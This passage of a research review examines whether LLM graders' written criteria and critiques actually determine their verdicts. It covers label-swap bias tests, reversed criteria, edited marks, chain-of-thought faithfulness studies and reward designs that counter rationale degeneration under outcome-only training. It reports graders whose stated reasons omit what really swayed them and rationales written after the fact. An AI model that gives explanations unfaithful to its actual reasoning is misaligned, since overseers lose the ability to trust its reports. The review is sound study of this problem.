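A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a grader analyses half of its cases soundly and guesses on the rest. Out of 100 pairs, it gets 50 right through sound analysis and 25 by luck, so a third of its correct verdicts have no sound basis. If each question had 1,000 equally likely answers instead of two, luck would account for about 0.1 percent. In general, if the grader analyses a share q of its cases soundly and there are k possible verdicts, the lucky share of its correct verdicts is

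(1 − q) / (1 − q + kq)

If a grader without a sound analysis picks between two verdicts at random, it is right as often as it is wrong, so its overall accuracy is enough to predict what share of its correct verdicts are lucky. The predicted shares are 22 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54 percent for RM-R1. The measured rates of 26, 34 and 44 percent are only roughly similar. Real graders can also use cues such as length and layout to do better than chance without any sound analysis.

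Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Neither fix is possible for a pairwise grader, because its task is to choose between two answers. DeepSeek-GRM gives numerical scores, but its training rewards only picking the right winner, so a guess between two answers still succeeds almost half the time.

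### Newer measurements

These graders all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, but its graders also date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers had GPT-4o plant one error in an otherwise correct answer, so they knew the right reason in advance and did not need an expert's list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether the grader's rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison, or merely restated the verdict.

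On a set of 245 hard pairs, the rationale supported the correct verdict in 85.7 percent of the cases checked for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 57 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 to 78 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They seem to come from tiny samples, since 85.7 percent is six sevenths and 44.4 percent is four ninths. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory, and it can't show whether graders have improved since the RM-NLHF team's test, because that test defined a good critique differently.

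Their results do show why it matters whether supporting rationales are counted across all cases or only across correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave a correct verdict with a supporting rationale in only 20.3 percent of all cases, compared with 76.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When only its correct verdicts are counted, its rate rises to 75.0 percent, which looks close to the best graders, because this leaves out the many pairs it got wrong.

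Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with a human annotator on 91.7 percent of a sample of 120 rationales. Its only errors were rejecting rationales that the human accepted, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. However, the annotator could see the model's labels, which may have raised the agreement.

### Whether the critique supports the verdict

A critique can also be checked against the grader's own verdict, without an expert's reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, call this critique–verdict consistency. A separate model reads the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decides whether the critique supports the verdict. The measure is the share of judgements that pass. It targets the third hard case, in which the verdict contradicts the critique. A judgement can still pass when its critique and verdict are both wrong, provided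 the critique supports the verdict.

The researchers tested two graders, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific answers. The criteria came from existing rubrics, so the results apply to the graders' critiques, not to criteria that graders write themselves. The graders wrote the critique before the verdict in one version and after it in another. In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first.

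Verdict-first grading also worked well as a training reward, producing the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was clearest with the smaller grader, although many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This complicates Wahi's finding that a grader agreed better with reference scores when it wrote its rationale first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. If so, the critique-first grader's reasons are at least partly faithful, and its verdicts are worse as a result. The verdict-first grader's critiques fit its verdicts better, but they cannot be faithful because it writes them after the verdict.

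## Whether the stated criteria produce the score

Since a critique written after the verdict can't be faithful, it is tempting to trust criteria written before it. The argument is short:

1. The grader writes its criteria and critique before its score.
2. A language model's later text depends on its earlier text.
3. The criteria and critique therefore determine the score.

The first two statements are true of a grader such as DeepSeek-GRM, but the third does not follow from them.

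### The argument from order

The text before the score also includes the answers. They can affect the score through the critique, or directly, with the critique making no difference. Putting the criteria first makes it possible for the answers to affect the score through the critique, but doesn't prevent them from affecting it directly.

A model can also reach a verdict before it finishes writing its reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

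A model may state a reason before reaching a verdict without basing the verdict on that reason. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) asked open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to decide legal cases and name the law they relied on. The researchers used each model's internal activations to estimate when it had settled on a verdict, and in every case they observed, it named the law before that point. When they kept the facts of a case fixed but asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the ban on torture instead of the right to private life, the verdict changed in only 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model.

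Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts, so part of the measured effect is probably instability. With 30 cases per model, the exact rates are uncertain. The timing result still matters because the models named the law before settling on a verdict, yet the verdict often stayed the same under a different law.

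A grader that has already read the answers can also choose criteria to fit a preference it has formed. If it favors the longer answer, for example, it could write "thoroughness, 40 percent" as its first criterion, apply that criterion consistently and give the longer answer a higher score. The criterion would still affect the score, since lowering its weight would change the result.

*JPO* (2026), which describes a system that predicts criminal judgments, reports a similar problem. A teacher model received each case together with the court's decision and had to write the reasoning. In early trials, it worked backward from the outcome. Requiring it to reason forward from the facts produced better training material, and the model trained on that material responded more reliably to changes in a decisive fact. DeepSeek's researchers had seen similar shortcuts when they told a grader which answer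 was best.

### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention test changes one part of the grading task and keeps the rest fixed, to show whether the verdict depends on that part. Researchers can also check whether the written reasons mention the change.

| What changes | What should happen if the stated criteria produce the score |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant label on an answer | The verdict stays the same |
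| The meaning of a criterion | The verdict changes when the new criterion requires it |
| The grader's marks on its criteria | The score changes to match the new marks |
| A flaw that the critique names | Fixing the flaw raises the score |

Researchers also need to measure how often harmless rewording changes the verdict. If it changes 20 percent of verdicts and reversing a criterion changes 25 percent, that is only weak evidence that the criterion affects the verdict.

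### Swapped labels

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Each grader chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers placed invented labels after the texts, such as a statement that one story dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. They then swapped the labels and ran the comparison again.

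The verdict shift rate measures how the labels affect the choice, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label. The two rates differ widely in the results for stories.

| Grader | Shift toward "2025" (points) | Reasons mentioning the date (%) | Shift toward "educated" author (points) | Reasons mentioning education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
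| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report the net difference in how often the grader chose the first text under each arrangement of labels. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so this figure can understate the number of changed verdicts, though it is a good measure of a consistent preference. For Claude 3 Haiku, at least 71 of the 100 choices must have changed when the dates were swapped, and none of its reasons mentioned a date.

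Labels for the author's gender shifted the verdicts by about 6 points or less in either direction, and no grader mentioned them. Ethnicity labels also had little consistent effect, but on the factual questions Qwen3 mentioned them in 46 percent of its reasons and Gemma in 25 percent. So a grader can mention a label that has no clear effect on its choice and leave out one that has a large effect.

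Some of the labels are somewhat relevant. A grader that cannot check a factual claim might reasonably give more credit to an expert's answer, or less to an answer from 1950, which may be out of date. Choosing a story because its author is "educated" is harder to defend. Even when the preference is reasonable, a reader needs to know about it to interpret the verdict.

The experiment's prompt asked graders for their chosen answer first and a brief reason second, and the graders wrote no criteria. The experiment shows that short explanations written after a choice often leave out what influenced it, but graders that write their criteria first need a separate test.

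### Criteria and locked evidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of grading summaries, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the grader compared two summaries that the same language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Their content was meant to be equivalent, so the grader had no good reason to prefer either.

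The researchers call a grader cue-invariant if labels that carry no evidence change neither its verdict nor its explanation. In symbols, the condition for the verdict is

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

where r is the verdict, X is the evidence in the texts and C is the label. A matching condition applies to measurable properties of the explanation. The researchers tested both by showing no labels, true labels, reversed labels or a credible but meaningless badge. In a fifth version, the grader saw reversed labels first and the true ones afterwards, and could revise its verdict.

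This framework tests whether irrelevant information gets into the grading, not whether the reasons produce the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also give a standard definition under which a faithful explanation does not change the distribution of verdicts once the evidence is fixed. That definition suits a grader that decides first and explains later, but a grader whose critique determines its score could fail it, because different critiques of the same answers would lead to different scores.

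The baseline grader gave a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria-guided grader had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the grader wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It then could not change the notes and was told to score from them alone. The researchers also tried to sway the graders by padding one summary with redundant text or rewriting it in a more confident tone.

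| Measure, range across the five graders | Baseline | Criteria-guided | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs recognised as ties (%) | about 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Verdicts revised after the true labels appeared (%) | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Shift toward the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Criteria made the graders much better at recognising ties, but also easier to sway with padding and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency lets an assertive tone raise the score. A grader could likewise cite "completeness" to justify preferring padded answers.

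The paper describes the criteria-guided method in two conflicting ways, which makes the comparison less clear. According to the text, the grader writes notes and scores for each criterion before giving its verdict. But the printed prompt only names the criteria and asks for a verdict followed by an explanation. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the grader did not have to write anything about the criteria before deciding.

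Locking the notes produced the most stable verdicts but also the most ties. A tie is the right answer for equal pairs, but a grader that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly stable. The researchers report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds.

One of the paper's measures of changed explanations is also puzzling. When labels appeared and the verdict stayed the same, the average distance between the old and new explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, distances that large mean the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two explanations of the same choice. In the padding tests, the distance was only 0.08 to 0.28. The evidence about verdicts is easier to interpret.

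### Reversed criteria

A more direct way to test a criterion is to reverse it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by clinicians. They kept each answer fixed and had Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite. A grader then decided whether the answer satisfied the original criterion and whether it satisfied the reversed one.

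The verdict changed as expected in 16.8 percent of pairs when Gemma-7b wrote the medical answers and in 32.2 percent when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them. According to the experimental setup, the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded both sets, although parts of the appendix loosely refer to the answer writers as judges.

In almost all the failures, the grader marked the answer as violating both the criterion and its opposite. This happened in 82.4 percent of the Gemma pairs and 64.7 percent of the Llama pairs. The grader may have ignored the criterion and usually output "violated", but an answer can also fail both versions. For example, if one criterion requires the answer to recommend an antibiotic and the other requires it to advise against one, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but this does not guarantee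 that every answer satisfies exactly one version.

A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, Qwen judged both answers correctly in 37.7 percent and both incorrectly in 17.8 percent. It accepted both in 21.7 percent and rejected both in 22.7 percent.

These figures imply that Qwen accepted about 59 percent of the satisfying answers and rejected about 60 percent of the violating ones. If Mistral's answers were as intended, Qwen did only slightly better than chance at this task. Its failure to follow reversed criteria may therefore be due more to poor comprehension than to a hidden reason for its verdicts.

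Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy was about 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, so the classifier can predict verdicts even if the grader reads every answer carefully. The reversal tests are better evidence because each pair shares the same conversation.

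### Editing the grader's marks

The closest test of the argument from order involves editing what the model wrote. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule determines the final answer from earlier steps. In one task, the model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted items true or false, then giving a total score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. The score should be the weighted sum of the marks, so each edit had one correct new score.

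They first measured how often the original score matched the model's own marks, then how often the score matched both before and after the edit. The rates were 44 and 17 percent for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model; 85 and 75 percent for Qwen3 32B; and 83 and 70 percent for Qwen3 235B, the largest. Larger models followed the marks fairly well on this task, though not reliably.

Size did not help in the same way when a model could find the answer without its written steps. In another task, models traced the variables in a short program and predicted its output. Qwen3 235B's output matched its own trace in 74 percent of cases, but matched both before and after an edit to the trace in only 16 percent. A model that can work out the correct output from the code may sensibly ignore a false step in the trace, but then the trace does not determine the output.

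An experienced grader may likewise identify the better of two answers immediately, and so need its critique much less than a weaker grader would. The critique might still describe the difference accurately.

Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one, so a teacher who corrects a wrong mark cannot assume that the final score will change to match.

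The problem largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the final answer from the marks. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own score, so using a program to combine its marks and weights would remove one source of error, though the marks could still come from a hidden preference. The models in this study filled in existing items and did not write new criteria, so the evidence concerns only the step from marks to score.

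### What written reasoning leaves out

These results add to earlier research on chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models influenced by biasing features justified their answers without mentioning those features.

Chen and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put a hint about the answer in the question and checked whether the reasoning mentioned using it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. Even with extended reasoning, these models did not reliably report how they reached their answers.

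Newer work suggests that whether a model's reasoning reveals a hint depends on the kind of hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that they had to solve, for example by arithmetic, before using them. If a model needs to work through the hint in writing, its reasoning is likely to reveal it. In these tests, models also often reasoned openly when they could have worked out the hint silently. The models had no instruction to hide anything, so the result does not cover training that rewards concealment.

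A grader can use a label such as "written in 2025" without writing about it, because the label requires no calculation. Checking a long proof for errors may take several written steps. A critique is therefore more likely to influence the score on questions the grader can't answer immediately. This is a reasonable inference from the chain-of-thought results, but none of these studies tested it on self-stated criteria.

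### Weak graders and silent influences

The results of the reversed-criterion study may mostly show that small models are bad graders, since its only grader had 7 billion parameters and made many basic errors. This explanation is less convincing for the other grader experiments, because Qwen3 235B had the largest education shift in the label study and larger models did not always follow edited steps better.

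Stronger models also sometimes keep decisions after their stated reasons stop applying. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, researchers edited the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer held. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0 percent of the valid cases and GPT-5 in 59.5 percent. Some of the remaining patients may have had another disqualifying condition that the model had not listed, in which case its stated reasons were incomplete. The model that validated the edits can also make mistakes.

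A second objection, from Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that an explanation can leave out an influence on a decision and still play a part in that decision. For example, an "expert" label might make a grader look harder for strengths in one answer. If the grader lists those strengths in its critique and the critique raises the score, the critique has helped produce the verdict without mentioning the label.

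Zaman and Srivastava measured this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. Their method, causal mediation analysis, separates two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

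"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 20 percent. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 35 percent, so the direct effect is 15 points. Leaving out the hint but using the hinted reasoning raises it to 45 percent, so the indirect effect is 25 points. The researchers average each effect over many questions. In the three smaller models they tested, the indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero on every task, even for reasoning that did not mention the hint.

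A model may mention a hint in some runs and not in others. With 16 samples, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90 percent chance of acknowledging the professor at least once. Two other small models stayed below 50 percent, and extra samples barely increased acknowledgment of hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Sampling a grader several times, as DeepSeek-GRM does to improve its scores, might therefore reveal some influences that a single critique omits.

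The automatic check for whether reasoning mentioned a hint was poor, with a precision of 36 percent and recall of 31 percent. The researchers repeated two of their other faithfulness tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. Their argument shows that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the stated reasons had no effect on the answer. This is less reassuring when the score is used as a reward, because a policy that learns to trigger the hidden influence will gain points whether the influence acts directly or through the critique.

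### Criteria written without seeing the answers

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM already hide the answers from the rubric generator. But Rubric-RM's generator learned from rubrics based on comparisons of preferred and rejected answers, so it may have learned to favor whatever distinguished the preferred ones.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, removed the answers from that stage too. Their grader, ReVeR, learned from a stronger model that wrote each rubric using only the instruction, then judged the preferred and rejected answers separately without knowing which was which. The researchers used the preference label only afterwards, to discard examples where the scores disagreed with it. The labels could still affect which rubrics were kept, but not what the stronger model wrote.

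ReVeR's judge marks every hard rule 0 or 1 and every general principle from 0 to 100. A formula then calculates the score:

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

The principles always contribute less than 1 to the score, so an answer that meets more hard rules scores higher. The judge can also run a short program to check requirements such as a word limit.

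In one example, a user asked for college advice containing the letter p at least 15 times. Answer A had 16 and answer B had 13. ReVeR used a program to count them and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written the same rule but chose B every time. When A came first, it wrote that only B met the requirement. When B came first, it wrote that both failed but B came closer. The stated count changed with the order of the answers while the verdict stayed the same, so the count probably didn't decide the verdict.

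ReVeR's rubrics were closer to human experts' than Rubric-ARM's were. On chat questions, 37.5 percent of ReVeR's criteria matched an expert's, compared with 24.2 percent of Rubric-ARM's. On instruction-following questions, 48.3 percent of ReVeR's matched, compared with 31.9 percent of Rubric-ARM's. ReVeR's preference accuracy averaged 68.1 percent across eleven benchmark scores, compared with 66.3 percent for Rubric-ARM, although ReVeR's models had half as many parameters. Further reinforcement learning for the rubric generator raised ReVeR's accuracy to 69.1 percent but made its rubrics less like the experts'.

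Liu and Wang also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on preferences chosen by each grader. Its average benchmark score rose from 53.9 to 57.9 with ReVeR and to 55.5 with Rubric-ARM.

The answer-free rubrics may not account for all of these gains, because ReVeR also has a different base model, a new teacher, separate scoring of each answer and a tool for running code, and the main experiments do not isolate the effect of hiding the answers. Hiding the answers does rule out criteria invented to favor a particular answer, and the formula guarantees that the score follows from the marks. But the judge could still give a mark for an unstated reason, especially on a principle that no program can check, such as vivid language.

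### Testing a stated reason

A rationale is evidence that the grader can produce those reasons for those answers, and it gives a reader specific claims to check. Its explanation of why an answer received a particular score is a hypothesis that needs testing.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. If a critique blames a low score on a missing source, an auditor can add a genuine source, change nothing else in the answer, and grade it again. If the critique gave the real reason, the score should rise more than it does after a neutral rewording. The auditor can then restore the original answer and remove the objection about the missing source from the critique. If the score rises in the first test but not in the second, the missing source probably mattered, but the grader did not need to write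 the objection to give the low score.

Neither test would reveal an influence that the critique never mentions. To find one, the auditor has to vary likely influences, such as length, tone and claims of expertise, while keeping the content fixed. These tests are also worth repeating during reinforcement learning, because the policy may start producing answers with features that were rare in the first audit.

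## What training does to the grader's own reasons

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a grader with a reward that depends only on its verdict, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-GRM. Under this outcome-only training, the grader's reasons can get worse while its verdicts stay as accurate or improve.

### What a verdict-only reward favors

Suppose a grader compares the same two answers four times, and one answer contains a factual error. The grader checks the facts in two gradings and compares the layout in the other two. One fact-check finds the error and picks the right answer, while the other misreads a date and picks the wrong one. One layout comparison picks the right answer by luck, and the other picks the wrong one. With a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, each grading's GRPO advantage equals its reward.

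Training makes each criterion more or less probable along with the verdict that follows it. A layout comparison that reaches the right verdict by luck is therefore reinforced exactly as much as a successful fact-check. When a fact-check leads to the wrong verdict, it is penalized as much as a layout comparison that does the same, even though its criterion was sound.

Luck evens out over many questions, so outcome-only training favors good reasons to the extent that they make verdicts more accurate. An approach that gives the right verdict in a share a of cases earns an average reward of 2a − 1, so guessing earns 0 and a check that is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.8. But irrelevant features often correlate with quality. If layout alone points to the better answer in 70 percent of cases and a weak grader's fact-checks are right in 75 percent, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, and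 training favors fact-checking only slightly. If the fact-checks are right in only 65 percent, training favors layout.

### Rationale degeneration

Wang and colleagues, who created the rationale consistency score, tested the effect of the reward directly by training two versions of each grader with GRPO on HelpSteer3. They started from the open models Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version earned a reward for its verdict alone. The other version's reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts'. The rest of the training was the same. The table gives rationale consistency, the average share of the experts' reasons that the grader recovers.

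| Grader | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Reward for reasons and verdict | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Outcome-only training lowered the grader's rationale consistency by about a sixth on HelpSteer3, the dataset it trained on, and by about 30 percent on creative writing, which was new to it. During training, the two versions of the grader earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but the outcome-only grader's reasons came to match the experts' less closely, and its rationale score ended about 24 percent below the other version's.

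The researchers call this rationale degeneration. Before training, most of the grader's reasons included specific evidence, such as the exact location of a mistake. Outcome-only training replaced many of them with remarks such as "the code has a logical error", with no location given, or "Response B is more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76 to 61.97 percent. With the joint reward, it fell to 0.05 percent.

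Wang and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only grader often picks a winner first and then praises it. The change in wording fits that explanation but does not prove it, because the measurement covers only the written reasons, which DeepSeek-R1 labelled. One-sided praise nearly disappeared under the joint reward, but this also has a simpler cause. The experts' lists contain only criticisms, so praise could never match them, and training would have removed it even if the grader compared the answers no more carefully than before.

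A different Alibaba team, which developed the RM-NLHF training method, saw a similar change in vocabulary. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the team counted 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in the critiques of an outcome-only grader, and 4,436 in those of a grader whose reward also depended on its critiques. The outcome-only grader used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, and "unusable" and "incorrect" less often.

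In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a grader's correct verdict came with reasons that missed the decisive points in a reference rationale, both before and after outcome-only training with PPO.

| Grader and test set | Verdict accuracy, before → after (%) | Flawed reasons among correct verdicts, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 |
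| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 |

The larger grader's verdicts improved slightly on all three sets, but its reasons became clearly worse. The smaller grader's reasons hardly changed, and its verdicts on RewardBench 2 improved enough to raise the share of all cases with both a correct verdict and matching reasons from 62.4 to 66.1 percent. Outcome-only training therefore does not always damage a grader's reasons, and these experiments do not show why the larger grader's reasons worsened more.

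### Rewarding the reasons

To reward reasons, Wang and colleagues used average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit when the matching items come early in a list:

rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of expert reasons)

Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the grader lists three, and the grader's first and third reasons match the experts'. The precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the second and third matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.29. Adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers this reward, and the researchers did not limit the list's length during training, so a grader could still gain by ending its list with guesses.

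This reward, used alone, led the grader to contradict its own reasoning. It did not depend on the verdict, so a grader that listed the experts' criticisms of answer A earned the same reward whether it then chose A or B.

They therefore multiplied the two rewards:

final reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The next table shows the GRPO advantages of the four gradings from the earlier example under each rule, assuming a rationale reward of 1 for a fact-check and 0 for a layout comparison.

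| Grading | Verdict only | Reasons only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, right verdict | +1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Layout, right verdict | +1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Fact-check, wrong verdict | −1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Layout, wrong verdict | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

When the two parts of the reward are multiplied, a lucky verdict no longer makes irrelevant criteria more probable, and expert-like reasons earn nothing if the grader then picks the wrong answer. Adding them would not have this effect, because a grader could earn either part without the other. But multiplying also means that a sound analysis with one slip at the end earns as little as a worthless one, and if every grading in a group fails on one count or the other, the group gives GRPO no training signal.

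The joint reward also produced more accurate verdicts on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether graders notice subtle differences and resist bias towards certain styles, and JudgeBench tests them on difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Base model and reward | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, product | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
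| Qwen3-30B-A3B, product | 87.1 | 82.0 |

### Policies trained with each grader

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each version of the 30-billion-parameter grader. On creative writing in the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the policy scored 41.1 percent before reinforcement learning, 62.0 percent after training with the outcome-only grader and 69.1 percent after training with the joint-reward grader. On hard general prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6, 19.1 and 21.2 percent. The confidence intervals for the two trained policies overlap on the hard prompts but not on creative writing. The team suggests that creative prompts often contain hidden constraints, such as required elements or word limits, that a careless grader does not check.

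R-Align also rewards a grader only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. Lai and colleagues used their graders to train Qwen3-8B and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation.

| Grader used to train the policy | 8B grader | 14B grader |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only training | 57.6 | 59.4 |
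| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The policy's average score started at 53.9, so every grader helped. But outcome-only training barely improved the 14B grader as a teacher and made the 8B grader slightly worse, even though it had raised verdict accuracy on most test sets. Some individual scores also fell while the averages rose. With the outcome-only 8B grader, the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 67.6 to 58.3, compared with 64.2 with the R-Align grader. The policy trained with the R-Align grader did worse than the outcome-only one on an instruction-following test, scoring 26.9 against 30.3.

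Lai and colleagues conclude that a grader's verdict accuracy poorly predicts how well it will train a policy. On HelpSteer3, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.947 for the share of cases in which the grader got both the verdict and the reasons right.

This contrast depends heavily on one grader, the publicly available RRM-32B. It had ordinary verdict accuracy but flawed reasons in 59 percent of its correct verdicts, and the policy trained with it got worse. Without RRM-32B, the results for the six graders in the table above give correlations of about 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for the combined measure. Six graders from two base models are too few to establish either number. RRM-32B is still a warning that a grader can score normally on a verdict benchmark and train a policy badly.

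### Human critiques as a bonus

The product gives nothing for a right verdict with bad reasons. RM-NLHF is more lenient and adds a bonus for the critique on top of the reward for the verdict:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × (critique reward) if the verdict is right

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. To compute the critique reward, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini picks out the core arguments in the grader's critique and in a human critique of the same answers. It then calculates the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the grader's arguments that match the human's) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the grader makes). The critique reward is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

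With λ = 1, the four gradings from the earlier example earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training still reinforces the lucky layout comparison, but only a fifth as strongly as the successful fact-check. If all the verdicts in a group are right, the rewards differ only because of the critiques, and training makes gradings with flawed critiques less likely.

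The researchers gave no bonus for wrong verdicts because they had found that these almost always come with bad critiques. When they gave the bonus for wrong verdicts too, the reward stagnated or declined late in training.

RM-NLHF improved verdict accuracy on all seven benchmarks compared with the same training without the bonus. The reported average for the 7-billion-parameter grader rose from 61.6 to 64.8 percent, but the seven scores listed for RM-NLHF average 63.4 percent, so the gain is probably 1.9 points, not 3.2. The other averages in that comparison are correct.

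The two graders differed more when the team used them to select and revise programs. In one test, each grader chose the best of eight programs written by a policy that solved 77.1 percent of a set of programming problems on its own. The success rate fell to 75.0 percent when the outcome-only grader chose and rose to 86.0 percent when RM-NLHF did. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the graders' critiques. It solved 82.3 percent of the problems with the outcome-only grader's critiques and 87.2 percent with RM-NLHF's.

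The team also trained a policy with each grader and used four language models to judge the policies' answers. On average, the judges chose the RM-NLHF policy in 52.3 percent of cases and the outcome-only policy in 39.4 percent. The judges' bias toward longer answers can't explain the difference, since the RM-NLHF policy's answers were shorter.

### A meta reward model that keeps learning

Most preference datasets contain labels but no human critiques. The simplest solution, paying the bonus where critiques exist and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere, did worse than outcome-only training. The researchers blame the inconsistent rewards. They instead trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that reads the question, the two answers and the grader's critique and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would give. Each training step has four parts:

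1. The grader writes several gradings of each pair of answers.
2. GPT-5-mini compares the gradings with human critiques where these exist.
3. The meta reward model trains on those results, then predicts rewards for the remaining gradings.
4. The grader trains on both sets of rewards.

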